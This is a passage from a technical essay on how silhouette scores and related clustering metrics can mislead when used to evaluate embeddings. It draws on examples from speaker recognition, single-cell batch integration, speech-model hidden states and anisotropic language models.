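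The algorithm may have had trouble doing so. A node in a group of 60 has about 35 links within its group and 48 to the group of 480, because that group is so much larger. Teng and colleagues also tested networks where every pair of nodes is linked and only the strength of the links varies. When links within groups were always stronger than links between them, the procedure found the correct groups every time, even with unequal sizes. So unequal sizes alone don't make the silhouette fail.

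ARI can also stay high when small groups are merged. Suppose an algorithm correctly finds a group of 480 but merges two groups of 60. The ARI is still 0.95, because most pairs of points that belong together are in the large group. With three groups of 200, merging two of them gives an ARI of 0.57. Romano and colleagues recommend AMI for unbalanced classes, but in the unequal case it is still 0.88, which is high for a result that fails to separate two of the three groups.

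### Naming clusters of speakers

Group sizes also matter when researchers find clusters first and then name them. Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026) did this in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, using a speaker-recognition network's embeddings of four-second clips from VoxCeleb1's standard test set. That set has 40 speakers, 25 men and 15 women, according to *Fairness and Privacy in Voice Biometrics* (2023).

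Xu and colleagues grouped the embeddings with single-linkage clustering. Each embedding starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, until only one is left. This produces a tree in which small clusters sit inside larger ones. They then looked for the cluster that best matched each speaker, sex, nationality, and combination of nationality and sex.

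They measured each match with a new score, the L-score, which is the lower of two familiar quantities:

- Precision is the share of the cluster's members that belong to the labelled group.
- Recall is the share of the labelled group that is in the cluster.

Both have the same numerator, the number of embeddings in both the cluster and the group, so the lower one is always the one with the larger denominator:

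L = (number in both) / (size of the larger of the two).

If a cluster has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, its L-score is 0.6, which shows that 40% of the group is missing from the cluster. The more common F-score would be 0.72, which doesn't correspond to a share of either the cluster or the group.

### Why Irish men score both 1.00 and 0.09

In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, the cluster for "Ireland and male" has an L-score of 1.00. It contains all the Irish men's embeddings and no others. But in a later paper by the same researchers, *Interpreting Hierarchical Organisation of Speaker Embeddings* (Xu, Wang and Plumbley, 2026), the cluster that best matches "Ireland and male" scores only 0.0916. Both papers use the same test set, clip length and clustering method, and apparently the same network.

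Neither paper explains the difference, but the likely cause is the minimum cluster size. The first paper displays clusters with more than 800 embeddings, and the second only those with more than 2,000. If the Irish men's cluster has between 800 and 2,000, it would appear in the first paper but not the second. The best remaining match would be a larger cluster that contains the Irish men and many others. An L-score of 0.0916 would mean that the Irish men make up about 9% of that cluster, which would therefore have between roughly 8,700 and 21,800 embeddings.

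Other results fit this explanation. "UK and male" scores 0.59 in both papers, and "USA and male" scores 0.65 in one and 0.66 in the other, so the tree seems to have changed little. The later paper describes a search through every cluster in the tree, which should have found the perfect match again. But the 15 clusters in its results are numbered consecutively, which suggests the search covered only the large ones. The papers also use different numbers of nationalities, 12 and 9, so a change in the labels may have contributed.

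When a cluster is larger than the group matched to it, the group's L-score can't exceed the group's size divided by the cluster's size. A group of 1,000 embeddings matched to a cluster of 10,000 therefore can't score above 0.1, however well the network separates it from everyone else. If this limit explains the 0.09 for Irish men, that score is no evidence that the network fails to separate them from other speakers.

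### How precision depends on group size

Precision can be low even when a cluster excludes almost everyone outside the group. Suppose a cluster contains 96% of group A and 2% of group B:

| Size of A | Size of B | A in cluster | B in cluster | Precision | Recall | L-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,450 | 48 | 49 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 50 | 48 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The cluster captures the same share of each group in both rows. But in the first row, one group is so much larger that 2% of it is as many points as nearly all of the smaller group, so the L-score is about half as high as in the second row. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the share of each group that the cluster captures, here 96% and 2%. Dividing 0.96 by 0.96 + 0.02 gives 0.98, the precision the cluster would have if the groups were equal in size.

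The same effect makes it easy for a cluster to be named after a large group. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, the men's cluster splits into "India and male" and "USA and male", and the latter contains smaller clusters for Irish, British, Canadian and Mexican men. American men account for 65% of the "USA and male" cluster. Xu and colleagues infer from this arrangement that, for this network, the patterns of American men's voices include those of British men.

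A simpler explanation is that the cluster contains most of the men who aren't Indian, and most of them are American. In a test set with mostly British men, the same cluster might have been called "UK and male". Americans make up 67% of the speakers listed for VoxCeleb1-H, so a precision of 65% may be close to what a random group of speakers would give, although the proportions in the 40-speaker test set could differ.

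The later paper also reports an overall score for each kind of label, which is another micro-average. It takes the highest F-score that any cluster achieves for each group, then averages these scores, weighted by group size. The overall scores were 0.98 for speaker identity, nearly 1 for sex, 0.77 for nationality, and 0.83 for nationality and sex combined.

These scores have different chance levels. The top cluster in the tree contains every embedding, so a group that makes up a share p of the data always has an F-score of at least 2p/(1 + p). If men supply 62.5% of the clips, matching their share of the speakers, the F-score is at least 0.77 for men and 0.55 for women, so the overall score for sex is at least 0.69. The actual score is far above this. But if two thirds of the clips came from Americans, that group alone would add at least 0.53 to the nationality score, even if the embeddings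 carried no information about nationality.

Xu and colleagues suggest that combinations of nationality and sex describe the tree better than nationality alone, because they score 0.83 instead of 0.77. But the 40 speakers fall into 13 combinations, with about three people in each. The network learned to recognise individual speakers and clusters each speaker's clips almost perfectly, so dividing the speakers into smaller groups could raise the score even if nationality had no effect. Shuffling the nationality labels among speakers of the same sex, while keeping each person's clips together, would show how much of the 0.83 comes from the smaller groups.

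### What macro-averaging can't fix

A macro-average prevents a large class from dominating the score, but it gives a class with very few points the same weight as a large one. Suppose one class has 990 clips and another has 10, and silhouettes within each class have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the clips were independent, the standard error would be about 0.006 for the micro-average and 0.032 for the macro-average, five times as large. The 10 clips may all come from one person, in which case the macro-average's standard error could be much larger than 0.032.

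A tiny class can also make the overall structure look better than it is. Suppose two accents have 495 clips each and silhouettes of 0.05, while a third has 10 clips, all from one speaker in one session, and a silhouette of 0.95. The micro-average is 0.06, but the macro-average is 0.35 even though the two main accents are barely separated. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) warns of this risk and advises against routinely computing both averages and taking the higher one.

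The better average depends on whether common classes should count more than rare ones. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend the micro-average for planning machine maintenance, where common faults matter most, and the macro-average for medical data, where rare conditions matter as much as common ones. For hidden states, reporting each class's silhouette with its number of clips and speakers is more informative than either average, because readers can see which classes raise or lower the score.

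Neither average corrects for recording confounds, and neither does sampling equal numbers from each class. If 90% of the patients' clips and 10% of the controls' clips come from a headset, a random sample of 100 clips from each class will have about the same imbalance. Sampling equal numbers from each combination of class and device would make both headset shares 50%, which cancels the device term in the earlier formula. However, the smallest combination would limit the sample size.

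## Single-cell biology: why silhouette scores fail with labels supplied from outside

A silhouette score can mislead even when the classes are balanced, because it also depends on the shapes of the groups and on which groups are neighbours. Single-cell biologists have examined these problems closely. Like pathologists, they need to distinguish a sample's biology from the effects of the laboratory that processed it, and many have used silhouettes to measure both.

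### One embedding for many laboratories

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Large projects combine cells from many laboratories, and differences in equipment, chemicals or handling can make cells of the same type look different. Biologists call cells processed together a batch, and they call the unwanted differences between batches batch effects.

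Integration methods try to remove batch effects by placing all the cells in one shared embedding. A good embedding keeps cell types apart and mixes the laboratories. These goals can conflict, since a method that put every cell at the same point would mix the laboratories perfectly and erase the biology. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, compared 16 methods on data from more than 1.2 million cells. Their 14 measures included these two, both based on silhouettes:

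- The cell-type score groups cells by type and rescales the mean silhouette S to (S + 1)/2. A high score means that the types are well separated, and 0.5 means that they overlap.
- The batch score takes the cells of one type, groups them by batch and averages 1 − |s| over the cells, where s is a cell's silhouette. It then averages over the cell types. A silhouette near 0 counts as good mixing and gives a score near 1.

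Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) argue in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* that neither score is reliable. They found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone that used silhouettes to judge whether a method had removed batch effects.

### Comparing groupings and comparing embeddings

The silhouette was originally used to judge the output of a clustering algorithm. Rautenstrauch and Ohler illustrate this use with simulated points that form three groups. The mean silhouette was 0.72 when k-means divided the points into two clusters, 0.78 for three and 0.62 for four, so it was highest for the correct number. Only the grouping changed, since the points and the distances between them were the same each time.

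Single-cell researchers changed how silhouette scores are used by taking the groups from labels instead of an algorithm and by comparing scores across different embeddings. Labelled groups can have any shape, whereas k-means tends to produce compact groups, which tend to score higher. Embeddings can also differ in ways unrelated to how well they separate the labels.

To show the second problem, Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated three layouts of two cell types:

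| Layout | Cell-type score |
|---|---|
| Round groups, close together | 0.86 |
| Stretched groups, close together | 0.77 |
| Round groups, far apart | 0.93 |

The two types are clearly separated in all three layouts, which the researchers consider equally valid biologically. For well-separated groups, a point's silhouette is 1 − a/b, where a is its average distance to the other points in its group and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. Stretching a group raises a and moving the groups apart raises b, so both change the score even if no cell becomes easier or harder to classify.

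### Different layouts with the same score

Very different layouts can also have the same silhouette score. Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated three layouts that all had a cell-type score of 0.65. One had two similar cell types, another had strong batch effects, and the third was an artificial edge case.

For example, suppose two laboratories each measure the same number of cells of types A and B, and the cells form four tight clumps at the corners of a rectangle. The cell types are 5 units apart, the laboratories are 12 apart, and the diagonal is 13. For any cell, half the cells of its own type are right next to it and half are 12 away, so the average distance to its own type is a = 6. Half the cells of the other type are 5 away and half are 13 away, so the average distance to the other type is b = 9. The silhouette is (9 − 6)/9 = 0.33, which rescales to a cell-type score of 0.67.

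Suppose instead that the laboratories have no effect, but the two cell types form broad, partly overlapping clouds. If a typical cell is 6 units from cells of its own type and 9 from cells of the other, the score is again 0.67.

In the first layout, the types never overlap, but each cell is closer to cells of the other type from its own laboratory than to cells of its own type from the other laboratory. K-means with two centres would split these cells by laboratory, and its ARI with cell type would be about 0. In the second layout, it would mostly split them by type, so the ARI distinguishes the two layouts, which the silhouette can't do.

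### Why a low batch silhouette can be misleading

An older version of the batch score groups all of a batch's cells together, whatever their type. Suppose the cell types in the rectangle are 100 units apart and the laboratories 5 apart. Grouping by laboratory gives a = 50 and b = 52.6, so the silhouette is 0.05 and the batch score is 0.95. This looks like excellent mixing, although the two laboratories' cells don't overlap. The large distance between cell types contributes to both a and b, so the distance between laboratories has little effect on the score.

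In a simulation with three cell types, Rautenstrauch and Ohler found that this older score was 0.98 for integrated data and 0.96 for unintegrated data. Similarly, a low silhouette for microphone in a speech study might only mean that speakers or words vary more than microphones do.

Luecken and colleagues' version avoids this by scoring each cell type separately. Within one type in the rectangle, the two laboratories are clearly separated, so the batch score is close to 0. For speech, the equivalent is to group clips by microphone within each accent or diagnosis.

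### The nearest-cluster problem

Scoring each cell type separately works with two batches but can fail with more. A silhouette score compares a point's own group only with the nearest other group, so a batch that overlaps one other batch looks well mixed even if it is far from the rest. Rautenstrauch and Ohler call this the nearest-cluster issue.

Suppose four samples contain the same number of cells of one type. Samples 1 and 2 come from one laboratory and overlap completely. Samples 3 and 4 come from another and also overlap completely, but the two pairs are far apart. A cell in sample 1 is on average 2 units from the other cells in its own sample, 2 from those in sample 2, and 20 from those in samples 3 and 4. The nearest other sample is sample 2, so a = 2, b = 2 and the silhouette is 0. The silhouette is also 0 in the other three samples, so the batch score is a perfect 1, as it would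 be if all four samples overlapped.

In a two-dimensional simulation of this kind, the batch score was 0.98 when the pairs differed strongly, 0.96 when they differed mildly and 0.98 when they did not differ.

Overlapping pairs like these are common because samples from one laboratory usually resemble each other more than samples from different laboratories. Rautenstrauch and Ohler write in their 2025 preprint, *Metrics Matter*, that biologists first used silhouette-based batch scores on small datasets without this structure, so the problem didn't appear.

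### Tests on bone marrow, lung and breast cells

Rautenstrauch and Ohler tested the scores on three collections of real cells: bone marrow cells from a NeurIPS 2021 competition, cells from the Human Lung Cell Atlas and cells from the Human Breast Cell Atlas. For each collection, they compared embeddings with no correction, mild correction and full integration. For the bone marrow cells, they also included an embedding with stronger batch removal.

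| Data | Cells | Batch score | Cell-type score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples from two sites | 24,704 | Favoured embeddings with stronger batch effects | Almost the same for no correction and mild correction |
| Bone marrow, full dataset | 69,249 | Same problem | Same problem |
| Lung | 584,944 | Correct order, but small differences | Similar for mild correction and full integration |
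| Breast | 51,367 | Reversed the order | Correct order |

The batch score clearly failed on the bone marrow and breast cells. The evidence against the cell-type score is weaker. That score sometimes missed improvements, but the paper describes no real dataset in which it reversed the order. It worked on the breast cells, where the types were well separated and batch effects were limited. The difference matters for speech research because most silhouettes there, like the cell-type score, measure how well an attribute is separated.

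The "correct" order of embeddings for real cells is also partly a judgement, since it appears to rest on how each embedding was made and how it looks when plotted. In simulated gene data, Rautenstrauch and Ohler controlled the batch effects, so the correct order was known. The batch score was nearly perfect and almost the same at every level of batch effect.

### BRAS and CiLISI

Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose batch-removal-adapted silhouette (BRAS), a modified batch score that replaces the mean distance to the nearest other batch with the mean distance to the cells in all other batches. In the example with four samples, b becomes (2 + 20 + 20)/3 = 14. The silhouette is then (14 − 2)/14 = 0.86, so the score falls from 1 to 0.14. BRAS also uses cosine distance by default, because in their tests it separated good embeddings from bad ones more clearly than Euclidean distance did. The Python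 version, *scib_metrics.bras*, also offers a stricter variant that uses the furthest batch.

They also recommend an existing score, CiLISI, which measures how well batches are mixed among a cell's neighbours of the same type. It is based on the inverse Simpson's index, an effective number of batches calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each batch. If half of those neighbours come from sample 1 and half from sample 2, the index is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. With four batches in the dataset, the index is rescaled so that one batch gives 0 and an even mix of all four gives 1, which makes this cell's score 0.33.

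| Score | Two separate pairs | All four samples mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual batch score | 1 | 1 |
| BRAS | 0.14 | 1 |
| BRAS, furthest batch | 0.10 | 1 |
| CiLISI | 0.33 | 1 |

If the two pairs moved from 20 to 200 units apart, BRAS would fall to about 0.01 but CiLISI would stay at 0.33. CiLISI, like the robustness index for pathology models, counts neighbours and ignores distances.

Both BRAS and CiLISI ranked all the real and simulated gene datasets correctly. However, neither shows whether a method has also removed the biological differences. Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated this case with data that had no differences between batches or cell types. CiLISI was high for these data, and only a low ARI with cell type showed that the cell-type differences were missing.

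### Replacing the cell-type silhouette with ARI or NMI

Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend ARI and NMI for measuring how well an embedding preserves cell types. Both scores ranked the embeddings as expected. Before computing them, they clustered the cells with the Leiden algorithm, which links each cell to its nearest neighbours and finds densely linked groups, which can have irregular shapes. Computing ARI on k-means clusters instead would bring back part of the silhouette's bias towards compact groups.

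ARI and NMI also depend on how many clusters the algorithm finds. Rautenstrauch and Ohler ran Leiden at many settings and kept the highest score. In a supplement to the preprint, they report that the highest-scoring result for one bone marrow embedding had 12 clusters, although the data contained 22 cell types. When they accepted only results with a cluster count within 20% of the number of cell types, some rankings changed. A study that compares layers should therefore fix the rule for choosing the number of clusters in advance and use it at every layer.

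Researchers have only partly adopted these replacements. *Stack*, a 2026 preprint about a model of single-cell data, uses BRAS for batch effects, but its total score still includes a silhouette score for cell type, along with ARI and NMI.

### sBEE

*A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* (Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues, 2026) tests common batch scores on simulated data. Each simulation isolates one difficulty, such as batches of unequal size, cell types that only some batches contain, or groups with different shapes. The paper identifies conditions in which each score fails and proposes a new one, sBEE (single-cell Batch Effect Evaluator).

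scib-metrics' *scib_metrics.sbee* describes the two parts of the calculation. One compares a cell's distance to cells of the same type in its own batch with its distance to those in other batches, and lowers the score if its own batch is closer. The other checks whether the batches among its neighbours of the same type appear in the same proportions as in that cell type overall.

sBEE combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. For example, parts of 1 and 0.2 give 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. The score for each cell type is then a macro-average over batches.

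Myradov and colleagues report that sBEE stayed reliable across their simulations, but they designed both the score and the tests. The example in their code repository, tastanlab's *sBEE*, compares sBEE with four older scores, but not with BRAS or CiLISI.

sBEE would be misleading for studies in which each class has its own corpus. A cell whose type occurs in only one batch gets a perfect score, because there is nothing to mix. In the emotion study with one corpus per language, treating language as the cell type and corpus as the batch would give every clip a score of 1.

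### High scores from artificial islands

Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, found another way tight groups can mislead. They trained Islander, a small three-layer network, directly on cell-type labels. On 11 collections of human cells, it beat the leading integration methods on the standard scores by placing each cell type on its own "island".

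However, the islands distorted the relationships between cells. In the developing lung, several kinds of fibroblast (a connective-tissue cell) form a continuum, but Islander split them into separate groups. The islands' positions were also partly arbitrary. Across three training runs with similar overall scores, the five groups nearest to one kind of fibroblast included as many as 14 cell types. When Wang and colleagues scored the same embeddings with broader cell-type labels, Islander scored 0.523 overall, below the 0.557 for principal component analysis.

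This matters for speech attributes that vary gradually, such as the severity of dysarthria. Suppose clips lie evenly along a line from 0 to 3, and a researcher labels them mild up to 1, moderate from 1 to 2 and severe above 2. Their mean silhouette is about 0.59, although the data contain no separate groups. Pulling each class into a tight clump would push the score towards 1 but destroy the gradual differences within the class. Fine-tuning a speech model on class labels could have a similar effect.

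### What this means for layer curves

Each layer of a model produces a different embedding of the same clips, so a curve of label silhouettes across layers, like the one for Whisper and dysarthria, compares scores across embeddings. It also uses groups defined by outside labels. Rautenstrauch and Ohler criticise both practices.

The silhouette for accent can rise even when the accents move no further apart. In the rectangle, suppose two accents are 5 units apart at one layer, two microphones are 12 apart, and each accent has equal numbers of clips from both microphones. The silhouette for accent is 0.33, as before. At a later layer, the accents are still 5 apart but the microphones are only 3.75 apart, so a = 1.875, b = 5.625 and the silhouette is 0.67. The score doubles because the later layer retains less of the difference between microphones.

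Computing the silhouette for accent within each microphone would give nearly 1 at both layers, which would show that the rise in the overall score came from the microphones. Unlabelled differences, such as the speaker's mood or distance from the microphone, could change the curve in the same way and would be harder to rule out.

Researchers can also test how a score responds to a known recording difference. Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*, blended uncorrected and corrected gene data in steps of 10%, then checked how well different scores distinguished the steps. They didn't test silhouette scores, but the method would work for those too. Researchers could use TORGO's paired recordings to remove the average difference between the two microphones from Whisper's embeddings in similar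 steps, then measure how much the silhouette score for dysarthria changes at each layer.

### When speech studies have a nearest-cluster problem

The nearest-cluster problem doesn't arise with two classes, because each has only one other group to be compared with. It therefore doesn't affect the silhouettes for dysarthric and typical speech. But if the same study used four rooms that formed two similar pairs, the silhouette for recording site could still be misleading.

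With more than two classes, the problem can also hide a real separation. Suppose the four samples in the earlier example are four accents instead. Every clip has a silhouette of 0, so a speech researcher would probably conclude that the hidden states don't distinguish accents. But the hidden states completely separate the first two accents from the other two. Computing a silhouette for each pair of accents would show the separation. The two overlapping pairs would score 0, and the other four pairs would score (20 − 2)/20 = 0.9.

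## Distance measures: how the same hidden states give different scores

A silhouette score also depends on the distance measure. Suppose four clips have two-dimensional embeddings. The accent A clips are at (100, 1) and (120, 1), and the accent B clips are at (100, −1) and (120, −1), so the accents differ only in the second coordinate.

With Euclidean distance, the clip at (100, 1) is 20 from the other clip in its accent, so a = 20. It is 2 from (100, −1) and 20.1 from (120, −1), so b = 11.05. Its silhouette is (11.05 − 20)/20 = −0.45, and the other three clips have the same value by symmetry.

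Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here the means are 110 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10 and 1, so the clips move to (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the corners of a square. Now a = 2, b = (2 + 2.83)/2 = 2.41, and the silhouette is 0.41/2.41 = 0.17.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. All four clips lie in nearly the same direction, so the distances are tiny, but a silhouette depends only on the ratios between them. The clip at (100, 1) is 1.4 millionths from (120, 1), 200 millionths from (100, −1) and 168 millionths from (120, −1). In millionths, then, a = 1.4 and b = 184, which gives a silhouette of 0.99. The clips with a first coordinate of 120 also score 0.99.

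Suppose the first coordinate comes from the microphone, with 100 for a headset and 120 for a phone. Grouping the same clips by microphone gives a second set of scores:

| Distance | Silhouette for accent | Silhouette for microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| Euclidean after standardising | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Cosine | 0.99 | −0.48 |
| Cosine after subtracting the mean | −0.49 | 0.99 |

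A researcher would conclude that the embeddings are organised by microphone if they used Euclidean distance, but by accent if they used cosine distance. A linear probe could identify the accent perfectly in every row.

### What each distance ignores

Euclidean distance does not depend on the position of the origin, but it does depend on the scale of each coordinate. It adds up squared differences, so coordinates with a wide range count the most. Standardising removes these differences, but it also gives noisy coordinates the same weight as informative ones. If one of 1,024 standardised coordinates separated two accents perfectly and the rest were unrelated noise, the silhouette score would be only about 0.001.

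Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors. In the example, changing the first coordinate from 100 to 120 mostly makes a vector longer, so the microphone has almost no effect on the distance. But the angles depend on where the origin is, and subtracting the mean moves it to the middle of the four clips. The headset and phone clips then point in nearly opposite directions, which is why the last two rows of the table are almost mirror images.

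Cosine distance can also hide a real difference because it ignores vector length. If class A lies at (10, 1) and (10, −1) and class B at (20, 2) and (20, −2), the vectors in B are twice as long as those in A but point in the same two directions. The mean silhouette is 0.71 with Euclidean distance and −0.5 with cosine distance.

Even when all vectors have the same length, silhouette scores from Euclidean and cosine distance aren't on the same scale. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. If every clip is at Euclidean distance 0.5 from the clips in its own class and 1 from the others, the silhouette is 0.5. The corresponding cosine distances are 0.125 and 0.5, which give a silhouette of 0.75.

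### Rogue dimensions in language models

Real hidden states often have a few coordinates much larger than the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They measured anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words, which would be near 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. It was 0.98 in XLNet's layer 11.

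The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates,

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (|u| |v|),

so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In that layer, one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6% of the average similarity. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions, meaning that their averages are far from zero and their variance is unusually high. In XLNet's final layer, the most extreme coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0.

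High anisotropy alone doesn't lower a silhouette score. Suppose one coordinate is 30 in every vector, and the other coordinates have a combined squared length of 100. Two otherwise unrelated vectors then have a cosine similarity of 900/1,000 = 0.9. Removing that coordinate would multiply every cosine distance by ten. Both a and b would grow by the same factor, so the silhouette wouldn't change.

A rogue dimension can distort the silhouette when its value varies from one input to another. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the similarities between words, then recalculated those similarities for the same pairs. The new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones in XLNet's final layer and 4.6% in BERT's layer 11, so a single coordinate had largely determined which words appeared similar. The researchers reached similar conclusions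 with Euclidean distance.

Setting these rogue dimensions to zero barely changed the words that GPT-2 and XLNet predicted. The mismatch between the dimensions' effect on distances and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Removing a rogue dimension still often changed a model's predictions more than removing an ordinary one. The rogue dimensions often had extreme values for full stops or for the first position in the input, so distances between words could reflect punctuation and position more than meaning.

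Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the models' similarity scores for pairs of words with people's ratings of the same pairs. Standardising was the most successful correction and improved the match in nearly every layer. After standardising, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better, so the distance measure had caused their apparent loss of information about word meaning.

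### The same problem in a speech model

Speech models have rogue dimensions too. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, examined XLSR-53, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 53 languages, using 1,000 Spanish recordings from Common Voice. They averaged each of its 1,024 coordinates over the recordings:

| Layer | Largest average | Second largest | Median |
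|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 90 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 286 | 29 | 0.5 |
| 23 | 28,145 | 8,154 | −473.1 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 |

The paper describes the largest average as several orders of magnitude above the second largest, but its own figures show a gap of about two to ten times after layer 0. The gap between the largest average and a typical coordinate is much larger, about 100 times in layer 12.

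Silhouette scores depend more on how much the largest coordinate varies than on its average. The paper gives the coordinate's standard deviation at layer 12 as 9,116, but that looks more like a variance, which would make the standard deviation about 95. Even then, the coordinate would vary by about as much as its average.

Rosina Fernandez and colleagues report an anisotropy of 0.46. Their formula averages 1 minus the cosine similarity, but they describe high values as more anisotropic. The average similarity could therefore be 0.54 if the formula is right or 0.46 if the description is, and both are well above 0.

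Similarities between windows had much the same distribution whether the windows came from the same recording or different ones. This doesn't rule out a recording confound in clip embeddings. Two short windows can differ greatly because they contain different speech sounds, and mean pooling removes much of that variation.

The researchers also tested whether distances remain useful despite the anisotropy. They took spoken examples of 30 Spanish words and used cosine similarity to search for each word in 1,000 sentences. With the best layer of XLSR-53, 54.7% of the top ten results contained the word, compared with 16.8% for MFCCs. One of the ten was the recording the example came from. Of the other nine, about 4.5 on average contained the word with XLSR-53 and 0.7 with MFCCs.

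Rosina Fernandez and colleagues show that a speech model's distances can carry information about words even when it has rogue dimensions. But finding another example of the same word is a different task from grouping clips by accent or diagnosis. The experiment also didn't repeat the search without the rogue dimensions, so it doesn't show how much they affected the results.

### When another measure beats cosine

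*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, models that turn sentences into embeddings. It uses each measure to score pairs of sentences, then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the correct labels in seven datasets.

The result depended on how much of an encoder's total variance was in its most variable coordinate. Parupudi divided the encoders at 1%:

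| Share of variance in one coordinate | Encoders | Correlation with cosine | Gain from the best alternative | Cosine after removing ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 9 | 0.324 | 0.055 | 0.417 |
| Below 1% | 10 | 0.602 | 0.001 | about 0.588 |

The last column shows the results after removing the directions with the greatest variance. This made cosine much better for the first group and slightly worse for the second, where those directions contained useful information. Removing ten random directions from the first group hardly changed the alternatives' advantage over cosine, so the improvement depended on which directions were removed.

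The best alternatives limit the influence of extreme coordinates. A rank-based measure replaces each number with its rank within the vector, so a value of 180 counts only as the largest. Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, so a difference of 20 in one coordinate counts as much as differences of 2 in ten others, compared with 100 others under Euclidean distance.

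The share of variance in one coordinate is quick to calculate for each layer of a speech model, but a high share doesn't prove that cosine distance will fail. In the four-clip example, the first coordinate holds 99% of the variance, yet the cosine silhouette for accent is 0.99 because that coordinate mostly affects vector length. Parupudi tested sentence pairs rather than clusters, so the gains in the table don't show how much a silhouette would change.

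### From best cluster to worst

*Improving Narrative Relationship Embeddings by Training with Additional Inverse-Relationship Constraints* (Figurski, 2022) shows how much one group's silhouette can change. Figurski trained two language models to represent the relationship between two characters based on their dialogue in *Star Trek* scripts. Three people sorted pairs of characters into six groups, and Figurski calculated silhouettes for 34 of these pairs.

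An earlier version of the analysis used Euclidean distance. Switching to cosine distance moved the fifth group from the best-defined to the worst-defined. The only reason Figurski could offer was the high variance of a group with only two examples. In a group that small, each example's mean distance to the rest of its group (a) is the distance to the other example, so one distance affects both silhouettes.

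A reversal like this can occur if both vectors are short. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.4 apart, which is close if the other groups are 50 units away. But they are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1, and each may point in nearly the same direction as a different group. We don't know whether this happened in Figurski's data. The case is a reason to be careful with tiny groups, but it doesn't show how much the scores of larger groups would usually change.

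### PCA and LDA

Researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before computing silhouettes. This also changes the distance measure, because differences along the discarded directions no longer count. In the four-clip example, principal component analysis (PCA) to one dimension keeps the first coordinate, where the variation is greatest, and the silhouette for accent is −0.5. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) keeps the second coordinate, where the accents differ, and the silhouette is 1.

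A silhouette score computed after PCA measures how well the classes separate along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. LDA instead chooses directions that separate the classes, so a silhouette score computed after it is closer to what a probe tests. A high LDA silhouette is therefore not evidence that the model organises its inputs mainly by that attribute.

In the Dutch study, de Heer Kloots and colleagues kept 36 dimensions for speech sounds. This is the maximum for LDA with 37 classes, because the class averages differ along at most 36 directions.

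The choice between PCA and LDA affected how large the benefit of training on Dutch appeared. The Dutch-trained model was clearly better than the others at separating speech sounds after LDA and with probes. Its advantage was less clear after PCA and in a test that used cosine similarity to check whether one example of a sound was closer to another example of the same sound than to a different sound. A researcher with only the PCA or cosine results could have underestimated what the Dutch model had learned.

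De Heer Kloots and colleagues scored LDA on held-out speakers, and their word analysis shows why this matters. For the audiobooks, they fitted LDA on 300 examples of 50 different words, with 768 coordinates per example. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, LDA can usually find directions that put all examples with the same label at the same point. It could do this even with shuffled labels, and the silhouette on those 300 examples would be close to 1. But directions found from shuffled labels would not separate the words when tested on new speakers.

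As with probes, testing on new speakers doesn't rule out a recording confound. Clustering by speech sound is fairly safe from this confound, because each speaker produces many different sounds on the same microphone.

### Silhouettes after UMAP

UMAP changes the distances more drastically. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points in fewer dimensions so that linked points stay close together. It is not designed to preserve the original distances.

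Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, tested UMAP on image models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They ran several clustering algorithms on embeddings of 26 image datasets and compared each result's silhouette score with the AMI between its clusters and the true labels.

Silhouette and AMI tended to rise together, more strongly when Lowe and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to 50 dimensions before computing the silhouette. This suggests that the silhouette can help estimate how well clusters match uncollected labels. However, it did not correlate well with AMI for untrained networks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that training moves embeddings from a shapeless cloud onto a curved surface with few dimensions, which UMAP can capture. They warn that the silhouette may therefore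 be misleading early in training.

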